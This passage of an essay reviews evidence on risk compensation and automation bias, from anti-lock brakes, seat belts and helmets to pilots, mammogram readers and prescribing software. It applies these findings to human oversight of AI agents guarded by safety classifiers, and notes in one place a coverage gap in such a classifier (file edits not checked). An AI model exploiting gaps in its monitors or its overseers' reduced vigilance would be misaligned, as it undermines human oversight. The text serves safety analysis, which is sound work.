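| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 27% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Hitting another vehicle on a wet road | 24% fewer | 12% fewer |
| All fatal crashes | About the same | 1% fewer |

The brakes did help with less serious crashes. In the later period, they reduced crashes of all severities by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans.

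Risk compensation is one possible explanation for the disappointing fatality figures. Drivers who thought anti-lock brakes would always save them might have taken bends faster. Researchers also suggested other explanations. Drivers startled by the noise and vibration might have lifted their foot off the pedal, or pumped it as they would with ordinary brakes, which stops the system from working properly. Drivers who swerved in a panic could now steer off the road, whereas a car with locked wheels would have kept going straight. Cars that left the road might have taken longer to stop on loose ground. Early systems might have had faults, and some models had become more powerful or sportier when they gained anti-lock brakes.

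NHTSA investigated with crash reviews, interviews, a driving simulator and long-term tracking of ordinary drivers. It found little evidence that anti-lock brakes had made people drive more aggressively. The only significant problem it identified was that owners did not know how the brakes worked. From 1995, the regulator and the industry taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then fell from 28% to 9%. If overconfidence had been the main cause, one might have expected the increase to grow as drivers came to trust the brakes.

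Alcohol may also have played a part. Harless and Hoffer, whose study Kahane and Dang summarise, found that drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected between 1993 and 1995, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–98, the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggest that these drivers took longer to learn how to use the brakes.

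Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the remaining 9%. The increase was 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads and a non-significant 4% on dry ones. This suggests that the problem arises when the anti-lock brakes activate, perhaps because a driver braking hard on a slippery road has little grip left for steering. General overconfidence should have shown up on dry roads too, although drivers could have become bolder only in bad weather.

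The benefits in the table also halved, as one would expect if drivers were slowly compensating. But the two analyses used different control crashes, and only the later one corrected for airbags, which many models gained at about the same time as anti-lock brakes. Since crash totals can't settle whether drivers compensated, a better test is to give similar drivers different brakes and watch how they drive, as researchers did with taxis in Munich.

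A safety layer for AI could also protect less than expected because people misunderstand it. A developer who doesn't know that Claude Code's classifier skips file edits may not review them, without having decided to take more risk. Explaining the gap might be enough to fix the problem.

### Stability control and automatic braking

Electronic stability control builds on the same hardware. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels when the two diverge. It can act before the driver has noticed any danger, whereas anti-lock brakes do nothing until the driver presses the pedal. Kahane and Dang combine their own results with NHTSA's 2007 estimates for stability control:

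| Fatal crashes | Anti-lock brakes alone | Adding stability control | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, all types | 1% fewer | 14% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Cars, running off the road | 9% more | 36% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Light trucks and vans, all types | 1% more | 28% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Light trucks and vans, running off the road | 6% more | 70% fewer | 68% fewer |

The estimates for stability control rely on crashes up to 2004, when relatively few models had it. The system has since become standard, and NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that it saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and more than 7,000 from 2011 to 2015.

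The contrast between stability control and anti-lock brakes fits Hedlund's first condition, that people compensate only for protections they notice, since most drivers rarely feel stability control working. But stability control also requires no action from the driver, so nobody can misuse it by pumping a pedal. We would therefore also expect it to succeed if misuse, rather than overconfidence, caused the poor results for anti-lock brakes.

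Automatic emergency braking is easier to notice, because it stops the car when the driver fails to react to something ahead. PARTS, a partnership that includes Ford, General Motors and Toyota, ran the largest study of it by matching carmakers' equipment records with police reports. The study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). Vehicles with the system had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front (MITRE, 2025). The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

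These are net effects, which include any change in how people drive. A 49% reduction could mean that the system prevents 49% of such crashes and drivers behave as before. It could also mean that the system would prevent 60% if behaviour stayed the same, but drivers get into dangerous situations 28% more often because they follow more closely or look away more. The net figure is enough to decide whether to fit the system, but predicting the response to a different protection, such as a classifier for AI agents, requires knowing which of these is happening. Police reports seldom record how a person was driving in the weeks before a crash.

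The results for pedestrians are just as ambiguous. Vehicles whose systems can also detect pedestrians had 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and wheelchair users. This reduction may be so much smaller than 49% because the systems are worse at detecting people, because drivers rely on them too much, or both. These crashes did fall, though, whereas Peltzman's theory suggests they might rise.

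### Speeding tickets in Israel

Traffic offences show how people drive more directly than crashes do. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) examined Israeli police records of 132,901 speeding tickets from 2018, along with data on 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. They studied three systems, which warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the vehicle ahead or approach a pedestrian or cyclist.

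Each system was associated with about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars of each model, the distance they travelled and the type of car. The researchers then also adjusted for parking tickets, as a sign of how willing a model's drivers were to break rules. After that, the systems had no significant association with speeding tickets on their own, but they were still associated with more speeding tickets among models with many parking tickets. Vertlib and colleagues conclude that risk compensation is confined to drivers prone to violations.

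That is plausible, since people who already like to speed have the strongest motive to respond to extra safety by driving faster. But the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers counted total parking tickets for each model, not tickets per car, so a popular model could look prone to violations because there were more of them to ticket. Adjusting for the number of cars may not remove this problem entirely. The researchers also had no information about individual drivers, and those who chose cars with these systems may already have been faster drivers.

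Research on airbags shows how much this self-selection can matter. Vertlib and colleagues describe one study that found more aggressive driving in cars with airbags, and a later one that attributed the apparent effect to the people who chose such cars. Selection can also make a device look safer than it is, if careful people are more willing to pay for it. A company that compares teams using an AI safety layer with teams that declined it could be misled in either direction. Seat-belt laws are more informative because they changed the behaviour of many people who had not chosen to wear a belt.

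### Racing drivers

Compensation should be unusually strong in professional racing, because drivers know their equipment well, have a great deal to gain from going faster and are free to do so. The Fraser Institute chapter *Regulation* (2023) quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. The study found that after NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose.

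This looks like risk compensation, but the restraint still made the drivers much safer. If it prevented 95% of serious injuries in a crash, for example, crashes would have to become 20 times as common to cancel the benefit.

The result is different for whoever pays for the cars, because a neck restraint doesn't protect bodywork and every extra crash adds to the repair bill. The same change in driving can therefore let drivers keep almost all of the safety benefit while leaving whoever pays for repairs worse off. A deployer who counts only the harms that a safety layer was built to stop would miss the harm to people the layer doesn't protect.

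## Experiments with seat belts, brakes and helmets

In the Munich trial, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which were still rare at the time (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, 1994). They wanted to test a prediction of risk homeostasis, that anti-lock brakes won't reduce accidents because the brakes don't change how much risk drivers accept.

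Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. According to Vrolix, the cars were of the same make and otherwise identical. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Taxis with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply in bends and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also got into more traffic conflicts, situations in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. Their accident rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a further year of records, the two groups did not differ in the number or severity of accidents, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should help most.

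Random assignment makes it unlikely that bolder drivers ended up with the better brakes, so the differences in driving are good evidence of compensation. One difference is ambiguous, though, because drivers with anti-lock brakes who braked very hard more often may have been braking too late or using the brakes as intended.

The accident counts are weaker evidence. Anti-lock brakes later reduced crashes of all severities by about 6% in American cars. A trial needs roughly 8,000 accidents to reliably detect a difference that small, which is more than one taxi company is likely to have in three years. The Munich result is therefore consistent with drivers offsetting all of the brakes' benefit or leaving a small part of it.

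For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo filmed taxis driving between Oslo and its airport. Vrolix reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and taxis without them by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. If anti-lock brakes shortened braking distance by the typical 14%, a car that needs 50 metres to brake on a wet road would stop only about 7 metres sooner. The drivers may therefore have given up more distance than the brakes gained them. But the study compared existing taxis, and drivers who like to follow closely may have preferred cars with anti-lock brakes.

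A Canadian experiment by Grant and Smiley suggests that people change their behaviour more once they have felt a protection work. Their 81 participants drove with or without anti-lock brakes and practised either normal or emergency braking. According to Vrolix, those who had experienced the extra control then accelerated and took a curve faster than the others. They also pressed the brake pedal harder, which is the correct technique with anti-lock brakes. If users of AI systems respond the same way, seeing a classifier block a disastrous command could make them bolder than reading a description would.

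### Drivers who put on a belt

These brake studies test how people drive with a protection and without it. Comparing people who always wear a seat belt with people who never do shows instead what sort of person chooses protection. Janssen (1994) examined both questions in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*.

Janssen wanted to know why the Dutch seat-belt law had reduced deaths less than expected. The report version, also called *Seat belt wearing and driving behaviour*, gives two possible explanations. One is selective recruitment, in which the law is obeyed mainly by careful drivers who would have had fewer crashes anyway. The other is that drivers become less careful when they start wearing a belt.

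In Janssen's experiment, habitual seat belt wearers and non-wearers drove an instrumented car along a 105 km motorway route. The non-wearers drove it twice, once with the belt on and once with it off, so Janssen could compare each driver's two runs. All the drivers also made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle. Vrolix reports that the non-wearers drove faster when they had to wear the belt. *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger*, a Dutch magazine article by Emous (1990), reports Janssen's conclusion that feeling safe made them drive faster and less safely.

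The follow-up is particularly useful because most experiments on compensation last a few hours. Janssen divided the drivers into four groups and promised one group a considerable reward for a year without an accident, much as Wilde recommends. At the end of the year, all the drivers repeated the motorway test. The new belt wearers showed signs that they were still adapting, as they drove faster and were more inclined to follow closely. A trial that measured behaviour only on the first day could miss part of the response.

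Seat-belt laws can save lives even if drivers go somewhat faster when belted. Belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in an accident by 40% to 50%, according to figures Vrolix takes from Elvik and Vaa. By a common rule of thumb in road safety, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed. If a belt reduces deaths by 45% and its wearer drives 3% faster, the wearer's risk of death falls to 62% of what it was, instead of 55%, so the extra speed offsets about 15% of the belt's benefit. The wearer would have to drive about 16% faster to cancel the benefit. But the 3% increase in speed raises the danger to pedestrians by about 13%.

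In an experiment with go-karts, Streff and Geller found a significant increase in speed among people who drove first without a belt and then with one. These drivers could feel the difference, whereas someone who has always had a belt has nothing to compare it with. Developers who have had an AI reviewer since the start of their careers may likewise never feel that it has made them safer, though they could still be careless for other reasons.

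Comparing wearers with non-wearers can make seat belts appear to reduce risk-taking. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) recorded who wore a belt on a Detroit freeway and measured the gaps between vehicles. Belt users left larger gaps than non-users and were less likely to follow within a second of the vehicle ahead, probably because careful people are more likely to wear belts. This is compatible with the Dutch results, since a person who follows too closely without a belt may follow even more closely with one.

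### Cyclists with and without a helmet

Researchers have also tried to separate these effects for bicycle helmets, with less consistent results. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg studied cyclists riding down a steep hill with and without a helmet. People who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one. But Gamble and Walker (2016) point out in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* that people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one.

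In the first result, regular wearers rode faster with a helmet than without one, but this does not prove that helmets make cyclists reckless. Regular wearers may slow down without a helmet because riding without it feels strange and exposed. A helmet law or safety campaign puts helmets on people who don't normally wear them, and those people did not ride faster with one.

Another possibility is that regular wearers became faster over months or years of wearing a helmet, and that a single day's riding is too short to produce the same change in new wearers. Janssen's follow-up makes this plausible, but belts and helmets may differ. Researchers could test this by giving helmets to people who don't normally wear them and measuring their speed again a year later.

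The procedure could also have affected the result. In one of the downhill experiments, Fyhri and Phillips told everyone to ride with one hand to increase the difference between the two conditions. Riders on an ordinary street would have more control and might respond less. The riders also rode both with and without a helmet, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Results from other studies of cycling speed conflict. Vertlib and colleagues cite one by Schleinitz and colleagues, which found that helmets had no effect on speed, and another in which men rode significantly faster with a helmet but women did not. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (Olivier and Walter, 2013) seems to describe the same result in men, but as a slight increase found only in low-speed areas.

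Comparisons between cyclists who wear helmets and those who don't also give conflicting results. In one study that Vertlib and colleagues cite, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't wear one. Yet Olivier and Walter cite research in which cyclists without helmets were more likely to break traffic rules. Neither result shows whether wearing a helmet changes how someone rides. People who ride in heavy traffic have more reason to wear a helmet and will meet more danger whether or not they wear one, while people who ignore traffic rules may also ignore advice about helmets.

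*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reports that a 2019 systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little or no support for the claim that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. If anything, the review found that helmet wearers cycled more cautiously. This is good evidence against a large, general effect. The greater caution is harder to interpret, because cautious people may be more willing to wear a helmet.

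Helmets would keep most of their benefit even if wearers changed their behaviour by a fairly large amount. Büth and colleagues summarise two large meta-analyses of cyclists who had crashed. In one, which covers 40 studies, helmets reduced the odds of serious head injury by 69%. In the other, which covers 55, the reduction was 60%. If we treat these as reductions in risk, helmet wearers would have to crash between 2.5 and 3.2 times as often to cancel the protection.

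Most of the studies behind these figures compare injured cyclists with other cyclists who crashed, so they can't show whether helmets make crashes more common. Studies of helmet laws come closer to measuring the net effect. Olivier and colleagues found 46% fewer cycling deaths after Australia introduced its law. That figure includes the effect of any change in how people ride, but also of any fall in the number of people cycling.

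Helmets also protect only part of the body. Neither of the two meta-analyses finds a clear effect on neck injuries. If helmets led people to crash 20% more often, wearers would still have far fewer serious head injuries, but about 20% more neck injuries.

### A helmet that could not protect anyone

Gamble and Walker tested whether wearing a helmet makes people take risks that have nothing to do with head injuries. They told 80 participants that they were in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned 39 to wear a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear a baseball cap, and described each as simply the mount for the eye tracker. The eye tracker did nothing, but the experimenters pretended to calibrate it.

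Participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned more pretend money. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. Players could stop at any time and bank the money from that balloon, but they lost it if the balloon burst first. Each person played with 30 balloons, and the risk-taking score was the average number of presses on balloons that didn't burst.

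| Measure | Helmet | Cap | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses per unburst balloon | 40.4 | 31.1 | 0.59 |
| Sensation-seeking score (out of 40) | 23.2 | 18.8 | 0.73 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Anxiety hardly changed in either group, so Gamble and Walker rule out the explanation that the helmet calmed people. How often participants cycled or wore a helmet made no detectable difference. If participants never thought of the helmet as safety equipment, the effect conflicts with Hedlund's condition that people compensate only for protections they notice. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind, which psychologists call priming. Many well-known priming results have failed to replicate.

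With 80 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 presses. The sensation-seeking questionnaire asks about general tastes, such as a liking for adventure and a low tolerance for boredom, which one wouldn't expect a hat to change within minutes. Participants filled it in only after they had put on the headgear. The helmet group might therefore have contained more sensation seekers from the start, which could also explain the extra presses. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, perhaps once in 500 experiments, but a repeat with a questionnaire before and after would show whether wearing the helmet changes the scores.

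It is also debatable whether the helmet group behaved less sensibly. If every bursting point is equally likely, a player who stops after k presses can expect to earn

k × (1 − k/128).

This has the same form as the textbook model of the driver, and the best choice is again the halfway point, 64 presses. Both groups stopped earlier than that on average, so the helmet group's extra risk brought it closer to the best choice. If everyone had stopped at their group's average, the helmet group would have earned about 18% more per balloon than the other group.

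Gamble and Walker say that if the result held up in real settings, people with protection against one hazard might take more risks with hazards it can't affect. They add that this would not necessarily cancel the benefit of the protection. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer who installs a filter for malicious instructions and then becomes less careful about wrong answers. One experiment with pretend money is weak evidence that this would happen, and a developer could also make the same mistake by misunderstanding what the filter covers.

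### How motorists treat a cyclist in a helmet

Walker had earlier studied whether a helmet changes the behaviour of people other than the wearer. In a study published in 2007, he rode around Salisbury and Bristol with hidden sensors on his bicycle and recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him. He rode at set distances from the kerb, with and without a helmet. Drivers passed closer on average when he wore the helmet, and he suggested that they thought a helmeted cyclist was at less risk.

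Olivier and Walter reanalysed his data and confirmed the average difference, but it shrank from 8.5 cm to 5.8 cm when they adjusted for the size of the vehicle, the city and the distance from the kerb. They then asked whether the helmet made dangerously close passes more common. Drivers passed within a metre 5.2% of the time when Walker wore a helmet and 4.1% of the time when he didn't, and the difference was not significant. The answer depends on how one defines a close pass:

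| Passes closer than | Odds with a helmet, compared with 1 without | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33 to 3.11 |
| 1 m | 1.13 | 0.76 to 1.68 |
| 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.44 |
| 2 m | 1.46 | 1.13 to 1.89 |

Olivier and Walter's conclusion that helmets are not associated with close passing is too strong. Only about 110 of the 2,355 passes were closer than a metre, too few to rule out an increase of more than 50% in the odds of a close pass. They also argue that Walker's large sample made a false positive more likely, but a large sample only makes small real differences easier to detect. It is therefore unsurprising that the difference often stopped being significant when they drew smaller samples from the same data.

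They make a stronger case when they question whether the difference matters. Most drivers left well over a metre, and a few centimetres make little difference at that distance. Walker's position on the road had a much larger effect. Drivers left him about 28 cm more room when he rode 0.25 m from the kerb than when he rode 1.25 m from it. Since Walker was the only rider and knew when he was wearing the helmet, he might also have unintentionally ridden slightly differently.

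Olivier and Walter note that members of the public have used Walker's result to argue against compulsory helmets. Whatever its size, the result is about motorists, so it can't support the claim that cyclists become reckless when they wear helmets. An equivalent in software would be a reviewer who reads a colleague's code less closely because a classifier is monitoring the agent that wrote it. The code could then become less safe even if the colleague and the classifier hadn't changed.

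### Protection that arrives for everyone

When a company switches on an AI safeguard for all its developers, it protects many who didn't ask for it. Janssen's non-wearers are the closest match in the belt and helmet studies, because they had to wear a belt they would normally have left off. Regular helmet wearers riding without a helmet are more like developers whose usual safeguard is down. Those cyclists slowed down, but they must have known they had no helmet, whereas developers might not notice an outage.

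A Norwegian study of new street lights by Assum and colleagues, which Vrolix describes, is an even closer match. They measured the speed of 273,780 vehicles before and after the lights went up. To rule out other causes, they also measured speeds on the same stretch in daylight and on a neighbouring stretch that stayed dark. With the new lights, drivers went faster on straight sections and bends, and reported being somewhat less alert. Video recordings also showed larger steering corrections when cars drifted within their lane.

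The drivers thus used some of the extra safety to save time and some to pay less attention, but this offset only part of the lights' safety benefit. In Elvik's review of road lighting, also cited by Vrolix, new lights reduced fatal accidents in the dark by 64% on average. That figure includes the effect of any change in how people drove.

The paint on a pedestrian crossing can't physically stop a car. In San Diego, Herms compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones, none of which had traffic lights or stop signs. Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted crossings, relative to the number of people crossing. One explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. In Los Angeles, pedestrian accidents at 104 intersections fell by 61% after resurfacing removed the painted crossings, though some pedestrians may have started crossing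 elsewhere.

Zegeer and colleagues later matched 1,000 painted crossings with 1,000 unpainted ones in 30 American cities, and found no significant difference in pedestrian crashes on two-lane roads. On roads with more lanes and over 10,000 vehicles a day, painted crossings had more pedestrian crashes, and the gap widened as traffic increased. The largest difference was in crashes where one car stops for a pedestrian and a second car, in the next lane, doesn't. Vrolix suggests that pedestrians on a painted crossing may be less likely to look for another car once the first has stopped. Similarly, a developer who has just seen a classifier block one dangerous command could fail to check the next one.

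## Experiments with automated checks in aviation, medicine and inspection

An automated checker, unlike a seat belt, gives its user information about danger. If it usually raises an alarm when something is wrong, people can take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. Psychologists have studied this response since the early 1990s, first in flight simulators and later with mammograms, prescriptions and circuit boards. Their experiments are closer to the use of AI safety layers than any road-safety study is, because a developer who relies on an action classifier is in much the same position as a pilot who relies on an alarm.

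In the standard design, some people do a monitoring task with an automated aid and others do it without one. The researchers make the aid miss a few events that people could still see on an instrument or image, and compare how many of those events each group catches. Missing an event because the aid gave no alert is an omission error, and following a wrong alert is a commission error. Omission errors matter more for AI safety layers, because the user sees nothing unusual when a layer misses a dangerous action.

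Whether the aid helps overall depends on three rates. Suppose people catch a fraction h of errors without the aid, a fraction a of those the aid flags, and a fraction s of those it misses. If the aid flags a fraction c of all errors, people who use it catch c × a + (1 − c) × s. That is better than working alone when

c > (h − s) / (a − s).

### Errors that the aid missed

In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, half of the 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator with a computer that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. The other half had only the instruments. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were always right, and warned the first group that the computer was not always right. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to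 announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events.

The loss was also large in a test of prescribing software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's drug list contained one mistake, such as a drug that the patient's condition ruled out, and a pharmacist rated six of the nine mistakes as serious or potentially lethal. The software warned of the mistake for three patients and did no checking for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to warn of the mistake and warned about a safe drug instead.

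Students missed 49.1% of the mistakes when they had no alerts, 8.3% when the alerts were correct and 77.8% when the alert failed to appear. They had a drug reference in the same program and had been told to check it every time. The false alarm makes the last figure harder to interpret, because a student who had just dealt with one warning may have thought the patient's problem was solved. The missing alert may therefore not account for all the extra misses.

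Both of these experiments used students, but *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested people who read mammograms for a living. Software marked suspicious areas for them to examine. The researchers chose mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The software had put no marks on the mammograms of nine of the women with cancer. Twenty readers who saw its output recalled these nine women for further tests 21% of the time, while 19 other readers who worked without it recalled them 46% of the time.

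Alberdi and colleagues recruited the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with the software also recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had marked correctly, 81% against 90%. That difference was not significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which could explain part of the gap. They don't seem to have been less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 readers without the software. Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see, but the gap remained, at 33% against 54%, when the researchers excluded six that experienced readers had found nearly undetectable.

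In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.23 of the five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.30. The reported p-value for this difference is 0.029, but the test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

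| Task and participants | Caught without the aid | Caught when the aid missed them | Share of unaided detection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator, 80 students | 97% | 59% | 39% |
| Prescribing, 120 medical students | 51% | 22% | 56% |
| Unmarked cancers, 39 professional readers | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Circuit boards, 42 students | 85% | 66% | 22% |

These losses are large enough to matter in the earlier example, where a person catches 80% of errors alone and then gets a layer that catches 90% of the errors it covers. If the person's own detection falls by 22%, the layer does net harm once more than about 48% of errors lie outside its coverage. If it falls by 56%, that threshold drops to about 23%. The experiments don't show which figure applies to a developer with an action classifier, but they do show that it is unreasonable to assume the developer's checking will stay the same.

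### Attention, trust and responsibility

One explanation is that people have limited attention and spend less of it on whatever the aid seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, so people have little reason to start checking again.

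An earlier pair of experiments supports this account. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation lasting four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting malfunctions that the system had missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected these malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

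The single-task result would make sense if steering and fuel management were using up the attention that monitoring needed. Some of the people with constant reliability had a system that was constantly poor, so steady performance may make people less watchful even when it isn't good. An AI reviewer that makes occasional obvious mistakes might keep its users more alert than one with the same average performance and no visible periods of poor performance, though this experiment doesn't justify adding faults to a safety layer.

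But competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. The prescribing students, the mammogram readers and the circuit-board inspectors each had one main task, and they still missed more when the aid flagged nothing. Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some students with a dose calculation and varied the length of the drug lists, and neither change affected how often students made omission errors. The longer lists hardly made the task harder even without alerts, so they were a poor test of complexity.

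In the circuit-board experiment, students had to uncover each blurred image by moving a small window over it, so Cymek and colleagues could measure how much they inspected and for how long. Students working after the robot uncovered almost as much of each board as those working alone, and took about as long. They also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students looked at the defects without fully processing them. They describe an earlier experiment in which people opened information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and afterwards had no idea what the information was.

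If this is right, a company can't use the time developers spend on each review to tell whether they are still checking properly. But too little attention could explain any missed visible defect, so testing this explanation requires a measure of attention other than the misses themselves. Cymek and colleagues propose recording brain activity.

A rival explanation, closer to risk compensation, is that people trust the aid too much. The flight simulator experiment gives some evidence against this. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, appears to describe the 1999 experiment and includes the students' estimates of the computer's reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so correcting their beliefs would have made them trust it more. Yet they missed far more events than students who didn't have the computer.

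Beliefs about responsibility may matter more than a general estimate of reliability. Students who agreed that the computer had let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44). This suggests diffusion of responsibility, although students who had noticed their own inattention could have given that answer to explain it. In a second experiment, Skitka found that pairs of students missed as many unannounced events as students working alone. The second student also had to solve arithmetic problems, so the experiment didn't test a dedicated second checker.

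Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent overreliance on automation. Before one set of simulated flights, researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots then shut down an engine in response to a false fire message alone, according to Aviation Today. Afterwards they said that a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, and another in which wrong computer advice misled radiologists at every level of experience, though the least experienced followed it most. The difference between what the pilots said and what they did suggests that developers answering surveys may also sincerely describe checks that they don't carry out.

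### Whether checking less is a mistake

If an aid is good, checking everything it has passed wastes time, so a sensible person will check less and sometimes miss something. This section has so far counted every such miss as a failure by the person. Alberdi and colleagues raise the possibility that the readers in their own study were making this sensible choice. They cite Meyer's research on warning systems, which suggests that ignoring a hazard because no alarm has sounded can be worthwhile.

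Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that a person who reads a command carefully recognises the danger 80% of the time. If reading a command takes a minute, finding each dangerous one takes 125 minutes on average, so reading is worthwhile when a mistake would set the person back more than about two hours. Now add a classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous commands and no safe ones. Only about one in 2,000 of the remaining commands is dangerous, and finding each one takes about 41 hours. If a mistake would set the person back a day's work, it makes sense to read every command before the classifier is added and to stop reading them afterwards.

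The mammogram readers may have made a similar trade. Readers with the software correctly cleared 94% of the healthy women whose mammograms it left unmarked, while readers without it cleared 88%. In a clinic that screens 10,000 women, the software might leave unmarked the mammograms of 6 women with cancer and 2,000 healthy women. If readers responded as they did in the experiment, those with the software would miss one or two more cancers than those without it and recall about 120 fewer healthy women. Real clinics recall far fewer healthy women than the test readers did, so the reduction would be smaller, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the trade was worth making.

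This defence is weaker for the flight simulator. If students with the computer had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to steering, they should have steered better than students without it, but they didn't. They also found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort. The circuit-board inspectors likewise saved no time. The students and inspectors may have saved some mental effort that neither experiment measured, but there was no other obvious benefit to offset the extra problems they missed.

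Jovchevski and colleagues instead judge such errors by what evidence people could have checked. In weak automation bias, which they compare to negligence, people act on a system's alerts or lack of alerts without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts the system. In strong automation bias, people know about the evidence and defer to the system anyway. Neither applies if no such evidence was available or if an employer gave the person too much work to check it. By this standard, a developer who misses a deletion command shown on the screen may be negligent, but one who approves a harmless-looking script may not be, even if both lose the same files.

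A deployer who assumes that users will keep catching 80% of dangerous commands will overestimate the system's safety, whether users check less out of laziness or for rational reasons. But users who have correctly decided that checking isn't worthwhile need a larger stake in the outcome or checks that take less effort, rather than reminders to be vigilant.

Even a rational decision to check less makes sense only while the aid stays as good as it was. Alberdi and colleagues tested what happens when the aid performs worse. Their readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it failed to mark only one or two cancers in each set of 60 cases. In the new set it failed to mark nine, and nobody told the readers. A third of the unmarked cases now had cancer, compared with at most a quarter before. Ten readers later answered a questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion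 of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

The readers could not easily have noticed the change, because they received no feedback when they and the software missed the same cancer. Users of an AI classifier are in a similar position if its developer changes the model behind it, or the users start giving the agent a kind of work the classifier handles badly. They would go on checking at a rate that suited the old conditions.

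### What people gain from imperfect aids

These experiments concentrate on an aid's failures, but the aid in the flight simulator improved performance overall. Students with the computer responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They averaged 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events that the computer announced correctly, but 2.3 fewer on the six it failed to announce and about 3.9 fewer on another six where it gave a wrong instruction.

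The computer's advantage depends on all events being equally important. If each of the six unannounced events had mattered more than about three times as much as each of the others, the computer would have done net harm. Much of the gain may have come from telling students which button to press. Students without the computer reacted to 97% of the six events when any reaction counted, but they pressed the right button for only 82% of the 88 events. A safety layer that only blocks or allows actions wouldn't provide that help.

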